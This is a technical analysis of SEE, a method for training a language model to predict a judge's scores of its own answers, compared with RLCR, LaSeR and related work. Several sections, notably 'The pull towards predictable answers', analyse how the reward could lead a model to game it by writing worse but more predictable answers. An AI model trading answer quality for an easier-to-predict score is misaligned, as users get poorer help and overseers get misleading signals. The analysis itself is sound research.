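RLCR's model also writes a short analysis of what might be wrong before it states its confidence. The analysis reduces error, but the reward reduces it more. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they had the RLVR model write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training on mathematics problems gave a similar result, with an error of 0.26 for RLVR and 0.10 for RLCR. Results varied more with other models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an error of 0.38 with RLVR and 0.09 with RLCR, while Qwen3-8B had 0.36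 and 0.23.

### SEE's reward

SEE uses a judge's scores in place of correctness. Each response receives its reward as follows:

1. The model writes an answer and a block with its five predicted scores.
2. Software checks that the block contains a whole number from 0 to 9 for every attribute. If it does not, the reward is −1.
3. GPT-5.4 scores the answer on the same five attributes.
4. Software computes answer quality from the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and agreement from the gaps on all five attributes.
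5. It combines the two: reward = 0.7 × answer quality + 0.3 × agreement.

In the AK-47 example, the base model's wrong answer had a quality of 0.41 and an agreement of 0.39, for which the formula would give a reward of 0.40. The trained model's correct answer had a quality of 0.96 and an agreement of 0.83, for a reward of 0.92. About three-quarters of the difference in reward comes from the quality term.

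A response with a readable block gets a reward of at least 0, so the penalty of −1 ranks even the worst readable response above an excellent one with a broken block. Because GRPO compares responses within a group, one broken block also affects the other responses. Suppose seven of eight responses get rewards between 0.5 and 0.7, and the eighth gets −1. All seven are then above the group's average, and the difference in training signal between the best and worst of them shrinks to about an eighth of what it would be without the broken response. The model therefore learns little else from such groups until it has learned the format.

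Quality leaves out complexity and verbosity because rewarding verbosity, for example, would produce longer answers. Agreement covers all five attributes because an accurate prediction is useful whether or not the attribute measures merit. Zhang and colleagues add that rewarding quality alone would let the predictions drift towards "an uninformative, overconfident constant". RLVR's near-constant certainty on HotpotQA makes this plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on quality alone.

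Because the combined reward applies to the whole response, a model can raise its agreement with the judge either by predicting scores more accurately or by writing answers whose scores are easier to predict. For example, if it always wrote at about the same length and level of difficulty, its complexity and verbosity scores would become easy to predict, and those two scores together make up two-fifths of the average gap.

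Zhang and colleagues also run this reinforcement learning phase alone, which they call Adapted RLCR. It uses the same reward, prompts, judge and number of responses per request as SEE, but no distillation. It trains on about 5,000 different requests, twice each, whereas SEE trains on 160 requests, fifteen times each. Despite its name, Adapted RLCR has neither the Brier penalty nor the written analysis of doubts, so it tests what distillation adds to SEE, not how well the original RLCR would work with a judge.

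### What the squared agreement term rewards

Zhang and colleagues square the agreement term to put "more pressure on large disagreements". They argue that with a linear term, a model could get most of the reward by predicting scores near the judge's average. They also compare their reward with RLCR's because both are nonlinear, but the two curves bend in opposite directions, as the table below shows. The last two columns assume a judge equally likely to give an answer 2 or 8 on every attribute.

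| Formula for the prediction | Cost of a one-point error | Cost of a four-point error | Ratio | Expected score for predicting 5 | Expected score for predicting 2 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEE: (1 − MAE/9)² | 0.210 | 0.691 | 3.3 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Linear: 1 − MAE/9 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Squared error: 1 − (MAE/9)² | 0.012 | 0.198 | 16 | 0.889 | 0.778 |

SEE's formula penalizes a four-point error about 3.3 times as much as a one-point error, compared with 4 times under the linear formula. It penalizes large errors more than the linear formula does, but it raises the penalty for small errors by a larger factor. The first point of error adds 0.21 to the penalty, and the ninth adds only 0.01. Squaring therefore puts the most pressure on small disagreements, contrary to the reason Zhang and colleagues give for it.

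Squaring the reward does discourage hedging, as intended, but it does so by penalizing large misses relatively lightly. The formula (1 − MAE/9)² equals 1 − 2 × MAE/9 + MAE²/81, and the last term offsets more of the penalty as the miss grows. In this example, where the judge's score is equally likely to be 2 or 8, a prediction of 5 is always three points off, while a prediction of 8 is either exactly right or six points off. The last term is larger on average for 8, so 8 has the higher expected reward. The linear formula lacks this term and gives both predictions the same expected reward. A squared-error formula makes 5, the average, the best prediction.

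This limits what a user can learn from a prediction. If the judge will give an answer either a 2 or an 8, SEE's formula rewards predicting whichever is more likely. An answer with a 55% chance of an 8 and one with a 95% chance should therefore get the same prediction. A squared-error penalty would favor predicting the expected scores, 5.3 and 7.7, which are more useful for choosing between two drafts. The effect is clearer with RLCR's confidence statements. If SEE's formula replaced the Brier penalty there, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct would score 0.70 when the model claimed certainty and only 0.37 when it stated 70%, so SEE's agreement term is not a proper scoring rule.

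The incentive against hedging is probably weak in practice. When a judge's likely scores cluster around a single value, predicting that value is best under all three formulas. If 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely, SEE's formula gives 0.86 for predicting 5 and 0.80 for predicting 4 or 6. Scores split into two groups mainly when an answer depends on one fact, as the AK-47 answer did, and then only some attributes are in doubt. Suppose helpfulness and correctness will both be 2 or both be 8, and the model knows the other three scores. Predicting 8 for both gives an expected agreement of 0.769, and predicting 5 gives 0.751. SEE multiplies agreement by 0.3, so the difference in reward is about 0.005.

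### The pull towards predictable answers

When the model knows how the judge will score its answer, SEE's two terms do not conflict. An extra point for helpfulness, correctness or coherence adds 0.026 to the reward through the quality term. If the model leaves its prediction unchanged and the extra point makes that prediction less accurate, the loss of agreement lowers the reward by at most 0.013. The model therefore never increases its reward by making an answer worse to match a low prediction.

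Uncertainty changes this. Suppose one answer will certainly get 4 on every attribute. The model can predict those scores perfectly, so the answer gets a reward of 0.7 × 4/9 + 0.3 = 0.611. Another answer will get either 2 or 8 on every attribute, with equal probability. Its average score is 5, but even the best prediction gives an expected agreement of only 0.556, so its expected reward is 0.7 × 5/9 + 0.3 × 0.556 = 0.556. The worse answer gets a higher reward because its scores are easier to predict. By the same calculation, a perfectly predictable answer could average up to 1.7 points less than this uncertain one and still get as much reward.

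The reversal also occurs in the milder case where only helpfulness and correctness are uncertain. If coherence is certain to score 8, an answer certain to get 4s on the other two earns 0.715, while one equally likely to get 2s or 8s on them earns 0.697.

RLCR's guarantee does not carry over to graded scores because it depends on answers being either right or wrong. With only two outcomes, the chance of success, p, also determines how uncertain the outcome is. The expected Brier penalty for an honest prediction is p(1 − p), and subtracting it from p leaves p², which rises with p. With graded scores, the average does not determine the uncertainty, since an answer can average 5 by always getting a 5 or by getting 2s and 8s equally often.

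Replacing SEE's agreement term with a squared-error penalty would not solve the problem by itself. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and equal weights on quality and prediction, as in RLCR, the expected reward for the best prediction would be the average score minus the variance. The answer certain to score 4 and the answer equally likely to score 2 or 8 would both have an expected reward of 0.444, even though the second scores one point higher on average. Giving quality a larger weight would make the reward favor predictable answers less, but any reward that penalizes unpredictable scores will sometimes favor a predictable answer over a better but less predictable one.

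The reported results don't show whether such a pull exists. Average answer quality did not fall below the base model's under SEE or Adapted RLCR, so any pull was too weak to outweigh the benefit of rewarding quality. But quality might have risen more without the agreement term. Testing this would require a run that rewards only quality, with the same requests and number of training steps. One could then compare the average scores and how much the judge's scores vary between answers to the same request. A pull towards predictability should reduce that variation.

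The trained model's answer in the flashcard example illustrates what a predictable answer might look like. It was a list of nine general troubleshooting steps, such as updating the program and checking for hardware problems, and the model closely predicted its middling scores. General advice like this may reliably earn a 5, while a specific diagnosis could earn an 8 or a 2. But the list was better than the base model's answer, and we can't tell from one example why the model gave it.

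### Other ways to train a self-score

*Post-Completion Learning for Language Models* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards accurate self-scores, but for reasoning problems with known answers. After its answer, the model writes a separator, an evaluation of its work, and the scores it expects for correctness and format. Its reward is the sum of the actual correctness and format scores and a consistency term, which is 1 minus the gap between predicted and actual scores. In use, the model stops at the separator, so the self-evaluation adds no computation and the user never sees it.

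The consistency term is linear, so it rewards the model for predicting 0 or 1 rather than a probability in between. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, predicting 1 earns more on average than predicting 0.7. The term also weakens the incentive to be correct. An answer with a 40% chance of success earns an average of 0.4 for correctness and 0.6 for predicting failure, a total of 1. An answer that is certain to fail also earns 1, because the model can predict the failure perfectly. The format score does not change this comparison. Improving an answer's chance of success increases the total reward only above 50%. Fei and colleagues combine the reward with supervised training on worked solutions, which also trains the model towards correct answers.

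The method also trains the model on self-evaluations written by GPT-4.1, keeping only those that correctly judged the accompanying answer's accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the full method averaged 67.93% answer accuracy across three models. Without the consistency reward, the average was 66.08%, and without the supervised training on evaluations it was 67.02%. These figures don't measure the quality of the self-evaluations. During training, the consistency reward stayed around 0.9 after early swings, but the accuracy reward also climbed to about 0.9. By then, a model that always predicted success would have earned nearly the same consistency reward.

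In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an agent's self-assessments as part of its reward. The agent comments on its progress before each action, and positive, neutral and negative comments earn rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1. To keep the agent from learning mainly to praise itself, they introduce these rewards only after a warm-up and phase them out towards the end of training. In SEE, by contrast, the judge's scores determine how much reward a prediction earns.

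Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, train a model to score its own solutions without writing the scores out. They choose a special token that the model never normally uses and, at the end of each solution, read the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. To get the self-score, they take the logarithm of this probability, subtract a constant, and multiply the result by a scaling factor. The constant is the original model's average log-probability for the token, a value that barely changes from one solution to another. Reading the score takes at most one extra token of computation.

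Yang and colleagues add a second training objective, the squared difference between the self-score and the verifier's verdict of 1 or 0. They give correct and incorrect solutions equal total weight so that the more common kind does not dominate. An unweighted squared error, as in RLCR, would push the score towards the true probability of success. With the weighting, the scores should be useful for ranking solutions but need not match actual success rates.

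In its basic form, LaSeR leaves the reward for the answer unchanged, so a solution gets no extra reward for being easy to predict. The self-score can still influence the answers indirectly, because the same network produces both.

In a related experiment, Damani and colleagues started from the RLVR model and applied RLCR's penalty only to the written analysis and the confidence, not to the reasoning or the answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA held at 62.0%, whereas it collapsed when the same penalty applied to the whole response. Calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning to answer and learning to estimate confidence may reinforce each other, and that the RLVR model may have been a poor starting point because it had already learned to be certain of nearly everything. RLCR started from the base model,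 so the comparison does not separate these explanations.

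## Distilling the judge's scores into the prediction

SEE's second phase, masked distillation, trains the prediction without rewarding or penalizing the answer. It makes no new calls to GPT-5.4, because it reuses the replies and scores from the reinforcement learning phase before it. One round has four steps:

1. During reinforcement learning, software saves every rollout that has a readable block of predicted scores, along with GPT-5.4's scores for it. It discards rollouts with a broken block, which never go to the judge.
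2. The software selects up to 400 of the saved rollouts, spreading them as evenly as it can over 25 cells. Each cell combines one of the five attributes with one of five score ranges (0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 or 8–9).
3. In each selected rollout, it replaces the model's five predicted scores with the judge's.
4. It fine-tunes the model on these texts, using each text once. Only the five score digits count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

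If the base model's reply about the flashcard program had come up in training, the training text would have kept the request and the bad advice about browser cookies, but replaced the model's scores at the end (8, 8, 8, 2, 2) with the judge's (2, 2, 8, 2, 4). The model would have learned to put low scores after that advice, but the loss would not have trained it to give the advice again.

Zhang and colleagues describe the loss as covering everything inside the score block in their main text, but only the five digits in their algorithm. The difference should be small, because the rest of the block is fixed text, such as attribute names, which the model already wrote correctly in every saved rollout.

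### Why direct targets teach faster

In reinforcement learning, a single reward covers both the answer and the prediction. Suppose one reply scores 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but its predictions are off by three points on average, giving it a reward of 0.76. Another reply to the same request scores 4 on all three, and its predictions are exactly right, giving it a reward of 0.61. If the group contained only these two, GRPO would make the first reply and its inaccurate predictions more likely, and the second reply and its accurate predictions less likely. The model should still learn to predict accurately, since accurate predictions raise the reward of any answer, but it needs comparisons across many rollouts to do so.

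Distillation gives the model a separate target for each score. The loss for each score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the judge's digit. Suppose the judge scores helpfulness as 2, but the model gives 2 a probability of 0.05 and 8 a probability of 0.6. The loss is 3.0, and training directly raises the probability of a 2. With reinforcement learning, the model would first have to write a 2 by chance. It might never do so, because it makes only one prediction per answer and SEE samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

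This loss is the logarithmic score, which can favor deliberately wrong answers when it forms part of a reward. That can't happen here because the answer is already written, so the model can't swap it for one that is easier to predict. The loss pushes the probability of each of the ten digits towards how often the judge gives that score to such answers. If the judge gives a 2 half the time and an 8 half the time, the best prediction puts half the probability on each. The loss doesn't account for how close a prediction is to the judge's score. When the judge gives an 8, the model gets no credit for having favored a 7 over a 1, whereas SEE's agreement reward does give credit for near misses.

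Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, compared sparse and dense training for judges that choose the better of two replies. The sparse version was reinforcement learning with one reward per verdict. In the dense version, a teacher supplied a target for every token of the judge's reasoning. The teacher was the same model with access to a human rater's reason for preferring one reply. Dense training scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher on chat, factuality and focus. Reinforcement learning did better on one mathematics test, where the larger model scored 87.4% with it and 81.4% with basic distillation. These results support SEE's design only indirectly, because the teacher's targets were more numerous and also carried the rater's reasons, while SEE's model receives five digits with no explanation.

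### Selecting for rare scores

According to Zhang and colleagues, middling scores are the most common in a buffer of open-ended replies. A random selection would therefore give the model much more practice at predicting a 5 than a 1 or a 9. SEE's software instead goes through the 25 cells in random order, takes one unused rollout from each cell that still has any, and repeats until it has 400 rollouts.

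The table shows the effect on an invented buffer of 100 rollouts, with one attribute and a target of 40. After four rounds, the software has taken four rollouts from each range, and the lowest range is empty. It reaches the target after five more rounds through the other ranges.

| Judge's score | Rollouts in buffer | Expected in a random 40 | Selected in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
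| 2–3 | 12 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 4–5 | 44 | 17.6 | 9 |
| 6–7 | 30 | 12 | 9 |
| 8–9 | 10 | 4 | 9 |

A model that always predicted the 4–5 range would be right 44% of the time on the buffer but only 22.5% on the selection. Balancing therefore makes a fixed guess less accurate, so the model has more to gain from using the content of the answer.

SEE's actual selection is less even because each rollout belongs to five cells, one for each attribute. A rollout chosen for its rare verbosity score may have an ordinary helpfulness score. If helpfulness were unrelated to the other attributes, only about a fifth of the selection would be balanced for it, and the share of 4s and 5s in this example would fall from 44% to about 39%. The actual drop is probably larger, since helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together.

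Balancing also distorts the mix of scores. In the invented buffer, scores of 4–5 are eleven times as common as scores of 0–1, but only 2.25 times as common in the selection. A model trained on the selection may therefore predict extreme scores too often when it is unsure. Reinforcement learning uses the natural mix and may correct this, but SEE's last cycle ends with distillation, so the finished model gets no further correction. Balancing still seems worthwhile, since agreement was slightly lower on all four benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues selected rollouts at random.

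Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta show the risk of leaving scores unbalanced more clearly in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). They trained a small model to continue a text, then write a critique of its continuation and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". As the continuations became safer, nearly all the training verdicts became "safe". On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, the model then called fewer than 10% of them unsafe. When Tan and colleagues trained the verdicts only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe text, accuracy reached about 86%.

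### Why the model trains on its own answers

SEE trains the predictions on GPT-5.4's scores for Qwen3-4B-Base's own replies. HelpSteer2 already contains thousands of replies with human ratings, which SEE could have used without calling a judge, but other models wrote them. Qwen3-4B-Base makes its own kinds of mistakes, and it has to predict how GPT-5.4 will score replies that contain them.

In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's judgment of text the student wrote. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from text from another source, usually the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares these two methods and reinforcement learning to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only whether you won. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, who reaches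 positions a novice rarely will. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your moves.

In the usual form, the student writes a response and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token. The token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Other versions compare the two models' probabilities over a set of likely tokens or over the whole vocabulary. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) presents all three variants together.

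Grading every token can save a lot of computation. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 team, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting model reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

SEE's second phase is on-policy in that the model wrote the answers, but it otherwise resembles ordinary supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 supplies no probabilities and does not grade the individual words of the answer. The saving that the Qwen3 developers measured is therefore weak evidence about SEE, which has five targets for a response that may be thousands of tokens long.

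The student's input also omits the human-rated anchors that GPT-5.4's prompt can include. Some of the judge's scores may depend on comparisons the student can't make, and more training would not remove that source of error.

### Why the phases alternate

Training runs for 15 SEE cycles, each with ten steps of reinforcement learning and one round of distillation. Each reinforcement learning step uses 16 requests, so a cycle covers all 160 requests once. With eight replies per request, a cycle produces up to 1,280 rollouts, and distillation uses at most 400 of them.

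The phases alternate because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model's answers. If SEE distilled only at the start, the model would learn to predict scores for answers it later stops writing. In the AK-47 example, the judge's helpfulness score rose from 2 to 8.

How badly outdated scores affect a model's predictions depends on what the model learned from them. It can still rely on having learned that calling an AK-47 a bullpup earns a low score, but if it learned that its answers to factual questions usually earn a 2, it will underrate its better answers. Repeated distillation is therefore most useful for a model that relies on typical scores.

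Even with alternation, the training answers are out of date, though probably only slightly. Reinforcement learning updates the model at each of the ten steps, so the oldest rollouts in the buffer come from an earlier version of the model. Distillation then changes the model again.

A simpler schedule would run all the reinforcement learning first and distill once at the end, on the final answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run, so their results can't show how much alternating adds. Alternating might improve the answers because, once the model predicts well, agreement should vary less between rollouts, and differences in reward would depend more on answer quality.

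### What masking protects

Masking removes the answer's tokens from the loss, so training doesn't directly make any word of the answer more or less likely. But the model uses the same weights to write answers and scores, so changing them to improve a score can also change the next answer. It is therefore true only of the loss that, as Zhang and colleagues write of training with the mask, "the update reaches the prediction and nothing else".

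Training on even fewer tokens can still change many of a model's weights and affect its answers. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distilled mathematical reasoning with a loss on one randomly chosen token per response, about 0.06% of the tokens. In Qwen3-4B-Base, one of SEE's two starting models, this measurably changed about 10% of the weights, compared with 25% when the loss covered every token. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 6.1% to 10.8%. The chosen token usually came from the solution, whereas SEE's score tokens come after the answer, so the effect on SEE's answers could be smaller.

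SEE's results show that masked distillation changes the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues used it without reinforcement learning updates, answer quality fell nearly 0.1 below the untrained model's on two of the four benchmarks.

Tan and colleagues argue that training a model to judge itself can improve its answers. Their safety model gave safe continuations 94.6% of the time across five benchmarks, compared with 91.1% for an earlier method without self-judgment. But a closer comparison on the hardest of those benchmarks supports the claim less, because a version trained without a loss on its judgments averaged 52.0% safe continuations, while the version they chose averaged 50.0%.

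Training a separate predictor, like the second model in Damani and colleagues' tests, would leave the answers unchanged because it doesn't alter the answering model's weights. The drawback is having to store and run two models.

### How much data SEE saves

The 160 requests are the first 160 different prompts in HelpSteer2's training set, with no filtering by topic, length or score. SEE repeats each one 15 times, and the judge scores new replies each time.

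| | SEE | Adapted RLCR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 160 | about 5,000 | 31 |
| Requests, counting repeats | 2,400 | about 10,000 | 4 |
| Rollouts to judge, at most | 19,200 | about 80,000 | 4 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that their method needs 31 times fewer requests, which matters when requests are hard to collect or need human work, as HelpSteer2's requests do for their anchor ratings. For a developer who has plenty of requests and pays for each call to the judge, the relevant figure is the reduction in calls, which is about fourfold. The rollout figures are upper limits on the number of calls, since neither method sends the judge replies with a broken score block.

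SEE matched the final quality and agreement of the baseline, Adapted RLCR, before using its full budget. It took about 800 requests, counting repeats, which is at most 6,400 rollouts to judge. By that measure, SEE needed about a twelfth as many judge calls as the baseline.

Distillation adds computation but no judge calls, because it trains the model on rollouts that GPT-5.4 has already scored. Over 15 cycles, it uses up to 6,000 rollouts, which provide up to 30,000 score digits as targets.

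### Imitating a judge, then rewarding correct verdicts

Tan and colleagues also trained a model to judge its own solutions to mathematics problems. They first trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce critiques and verdicts by GPT OSS 120B, on general text and then on competition mathematics. They then stopped training on GPT OSS 120B's outputs and rewarded the model's own verdicts. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched a rule-based check of the solution, 0 if it did not, and −0.1 if the model failed to give a verdict.

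The table shows whether the verdicts helped the model choose among eight of its own solutions. Each number is the accuracy of the chosen solution minus the average accuracy of all eight, in percentage points.

| Training stage | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on general text | +4.9 | +4.5 | −2.0 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Imitation on mathematics | +7.7 | +3.4 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +4.1 |
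| Reward for correct verdicts | +8.6 | +4.3 | +6.4 | +5.8 | +2.0 |

After the reward stage, the gain was larger on all four mathematics benchmarks but smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which covers science. Each stage continued from the previous one, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. AMC23 is so small that a single problem is worth about 2.6 points.

For Tan and colleagues, imitating the teacher is only a substitute for the real goal, because the teacher can be wrong about whether a solution is correct. SEE trains the model to predict the judge's score itself, so it can keep using imitation throughout training, though the model will also learn any mistakes the judge makes consistently.

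Their reward stage also avoids mixing credit the way SEE's reinforcement learning does. The model writes four critiques of the same solution, and training compares their rewards only with one another, so a good solution can't make a bad verdict more likely. SEE could do something similar by sampling several predictions for each answer and comparing how well they match the judge's scores. The judge would still need to score each answer only once.

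## What each phase does to answers and predictions

SEE alternates reinforcement learning, which rewards the answer and the prediction together, with masked distillation, which trains only the five predicted scores. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each phase alone. GPT-5.4, the training judge, scored all the answers.

| Test set | Measure | Untrained | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation alone | Both (SEE) |
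|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Quality | 0.644 | 0.662 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| | Agreement | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.731 |
| AlpacaEval | Quality | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.711 | 0.792 |
| | Agreement | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | Quality | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.472 | 0.575 |
| | Agreement | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | Quality | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.464 | 0.567 |
| | Agreement | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.609 |

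The distillation-only run follows SEE closely but skips the reinforcement learning updates. The model still writes replies, and GPT-5.4 still scores them. The reinforcement learning column shows Adapted RLCR, which lacks distillation and also differs from SEE in its training requests. It used about 5,000 different requests and 48 requests per training step, compared with SEE's 160 and 16. A cleaner comparison would run reinforcement learning alone on SEE's 160 requests, fifteen times each, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run. Some of the gap between Adapted RLCR and SEE may therefore come from the choice and repetition of requests.

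### Where the gain in agreement comes from

On WildBench, SEE raised agreement by 0.105, compared with 0.097 for distillation alone and 0.037 for reinforcement learning alone. The untrained model missed the judge's score by about 2.6 points per attribute, the model trained only with reinforcement learning (Adapted RLCR) by 2.4, and the SEE and distillation-only models by about 2.0. The pattern was similar on Arena-Hard, where agreement rose by 0.092 with SEE, 0.089 with distillation alone and 0.030 with reinforcement learning alone. On both sets, the separate gains add up to more than SEE's gain, so the two phases probably correct some of the same errors.

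Distillation alone achieved about two-thirds of SEE's gain on HelpSteer2 but only a quarter on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning alone did slightly better. Qwen also writes its best answers on AlpacaEval. If the untrained model mostly predicted 8s for merit, as it did in the two printed cases, its predictions were already more accurate there, leaving less for distillation to correct.

Better answers could also have raised agreement, as they did in the AK-47 case. They explain little of the gain on the three public benchmarks, because SEE's answer quality there is within 0.007 of the untrained model's. If Qwen had kept its old predictions, and those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence had all been too high, the rise in quality on WildBench would have added about 0.006 to agreement, out of an actual gain of 0.105. On HelpSteer2, where quality rose by 0.060, the same calculation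 gives 0.059 out of 0.099. Better answers may account for over half of SEE's gain on HelpSteer2, although distillation alone raised agreement there by 0.064 with almost no change in quality.

Distillation must have changed the predictions on WildBench too. If the model had kept predicting 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 while its answer quality fell to 0.464, its agreement score would have been about 0.43, assuming it missed complexity and verbosity by two points each. Its actual score was 0.601, so it must have lowered its predictions for merit.

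However, lowering every prediction by the same amount would have helped, and that takes no ability to tell good answers from bad. On HelpSteer2, a predictor that always gave the same scores would get an estimated 0.70. SEE is a little higher at 0.731, distillation alone is about level at 0.696, and Adapted RLCR is lower at 0.675. The estimate is rough, so SEE's narrow lead is weak evidence that it beats a good constant prediction. SEE's gain over the untrained model was still widespread. Its prediction was closer to the judge's scores than the untrained model's on 70% of HelpSteer2 requests, counting ties as half.

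### What reinforcement learning does for the answers

Removing reinforcement learning from SEE lowers answer quality by 0.062 on HelpSteer2, 0.081 on AlpacaEval, and 0.103 on both Arena-Hard and WildBench. SEE therefore needs reinforcement learning to keep its answers as good as the untrained model's. It is less certain that reinforcement learning makes them better, because SEE's only clear gain over the untrained model is on HelpSteer2, which also supplied its training requests. The gains on the other three datasets are between 0.004 and 0.007.

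Zhang and colleagues ran each condition once and reported no error bars. The closest they came to a repeat was a batch-matched control, in which they retrained SEE with Adapted RLCR's batch size of 48.

| Test set | SEE, batch 16: quality | Agreement | SEE, batch 48: quality | Agreement | Adapted RLCR, batch 48: quality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.662 | 0.675 |
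| AlpacaEval | 0.792 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.741 | 0.789 | 0.716 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.575 | 0.609 | 0.577 | 0.591 | 0.569 | 0.547 |
| WildBench | 0.567 | 0.609 | 0.561 | 0.587 | 0.561 | 0.541 |

SEE still leads in agreement by 0.025 to 0.047 when batch sizes are matched, so batch size doesn't explain that lead. Its lead in answer quality remains clear only on HelpSteer2. At batch size 48, SEE's answers scored slightly below both Adapted RLCR's and the untrained model's on AlpacaEval, and tied with Adapted RLCR's on WildBench.

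The two SEE runs differ by up to 0.006 in quality and 0.022 in agreement. SEE's quality gains on the three public benchmarks are about as small as the difference between runs, so quality is better described as unchanged. Its agreement gains of 0.044 to 0.105 over the untrained model are clearly larger than that difference. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, distillation alone reached higher agreement than SEE did at batch size 48, so there is no good evidence that reinforcement learning improved agreement on those sets after distillation.

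GPT-5.4 was also the judge during training, so any gain in quality may partly reflect features that GPT-5.4 in particular rewards. Zhang and colleagues did not have people rate the answers.

### Why distillation alone lowered answer quality

Distillation alone left quality on HelpSteer2 almost unchanged but reduced it by 0.077 on AlpacaEval and by 0.096 on Arena-Hard and WildBench. These reductions amount to 0.7 to 0.9 points on the average merit score, even though the training loss excluded the text of the answers. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim by Zhang and colleagues that distillation sharpens the prediction "while leaving the answer untouched".

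The second measure of quality shows much less damage. On the three public benchmarks, GPT-5.4 also compared each trained model's answer with the untrained model's and picked the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means the two models did equally well.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.534 | 0.502 | 0.537 |
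| Distillation alone | 0.495 | 0.470 | 0.473 |
| Both (SEE) | 0.592 | 0.518 | 0.581 |

(Zhang and colleagues give Adapted RLCR's win rate on WildBench as 0.531 in another table.)

On AlpacaEval, distillation alone lowered quality by 0.077, yet the model lost only one more comparison than it won in every hundred. SEE gained 0.004 in quality and won 18 more comparisons than it lost in every hundred. Both models did better in direct comparisons than on the quality measure.

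A few disastrous answers would not produce this combination. If the distilled model's other answers were as good as the untrained model's, a win rate of 0.495 would mean that it failed completely on only about 1% of requests. Even if each of those answers had dropped from a perfect score to zero, average quality would have fallen by only 0.01. By the same reasoning, average quality on Arena-Hard would have fallen by at most 0.06, but the observed fall was 0.096.

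Some of the damage is probably real, since all three win rates are below 0.5. The answers and predictions share the same weights, and distillation updates those weights up to about 190 times (fifteen rounds of up to 400 texts, in batches of 32), at twice the learning rate of the reinforcement learning phase. Reinforcement learning includes a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, but the settings listed for distillation include none. In SEE, the reinforcement learning steps between rounds may undo any harm distillation does to the answers.

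*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a side effect of this kind in Gemma 3 4B, a model of similar size. After fine-tuning on trivia answers followed by confidence statements, the model's accuracy on new trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training data were probably not the cause, because accuracy also fell, to 49.6%, in an earlier run that used only questions the model usually answered correctly. The analogy with SEE is loose, because Cacioli's loss covered the answers as well as the confidence statements.

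*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some reason to expect less interference. Altering a model's internal state just before it wrote an answer did not affect the confidence it stated afterwards. The model seemed to form its confidence after the answer, through a separate computation. Training might therefore improve this later computation without disturbing the one that produces the answer. But the model uses the same weights at every position in the text, so training could still damage its answers.

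The averages may also overstate the damage, because Zhang and colleagues count only responses with a readable score block. Suppose the untrained model often broke the format on hard requests, where its answers were also poor. If training made those blocks readable, the poor answers would enter the average and lower it, even if no answer had become worse. The win rates would hardly change, because each comparison uses two answers to the same request. This would explain why they favor both the distilled model and SEE.

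The effect would have to be large. If the newly counted answers had an average quality of 0.2, they would need to make up about a quarter of the distilled model's responses on Arena-Hard and an eighth on AlpacaEval. It is also unclear why training only on digits would repair the rest of the block. But fine-tuning on numbers can affect format unexpectedly. In a control run, Cacioli trained the model on the same answers but shuffled the confidence figures among them. Only 66 of its 498 responses to a multiple-choice test were readable, compared with 470 after training on the real figures. Zhang and colleagues could test the explanation by publishing the share of readable responses and comparing quality only on requests where every model gave a readable response.

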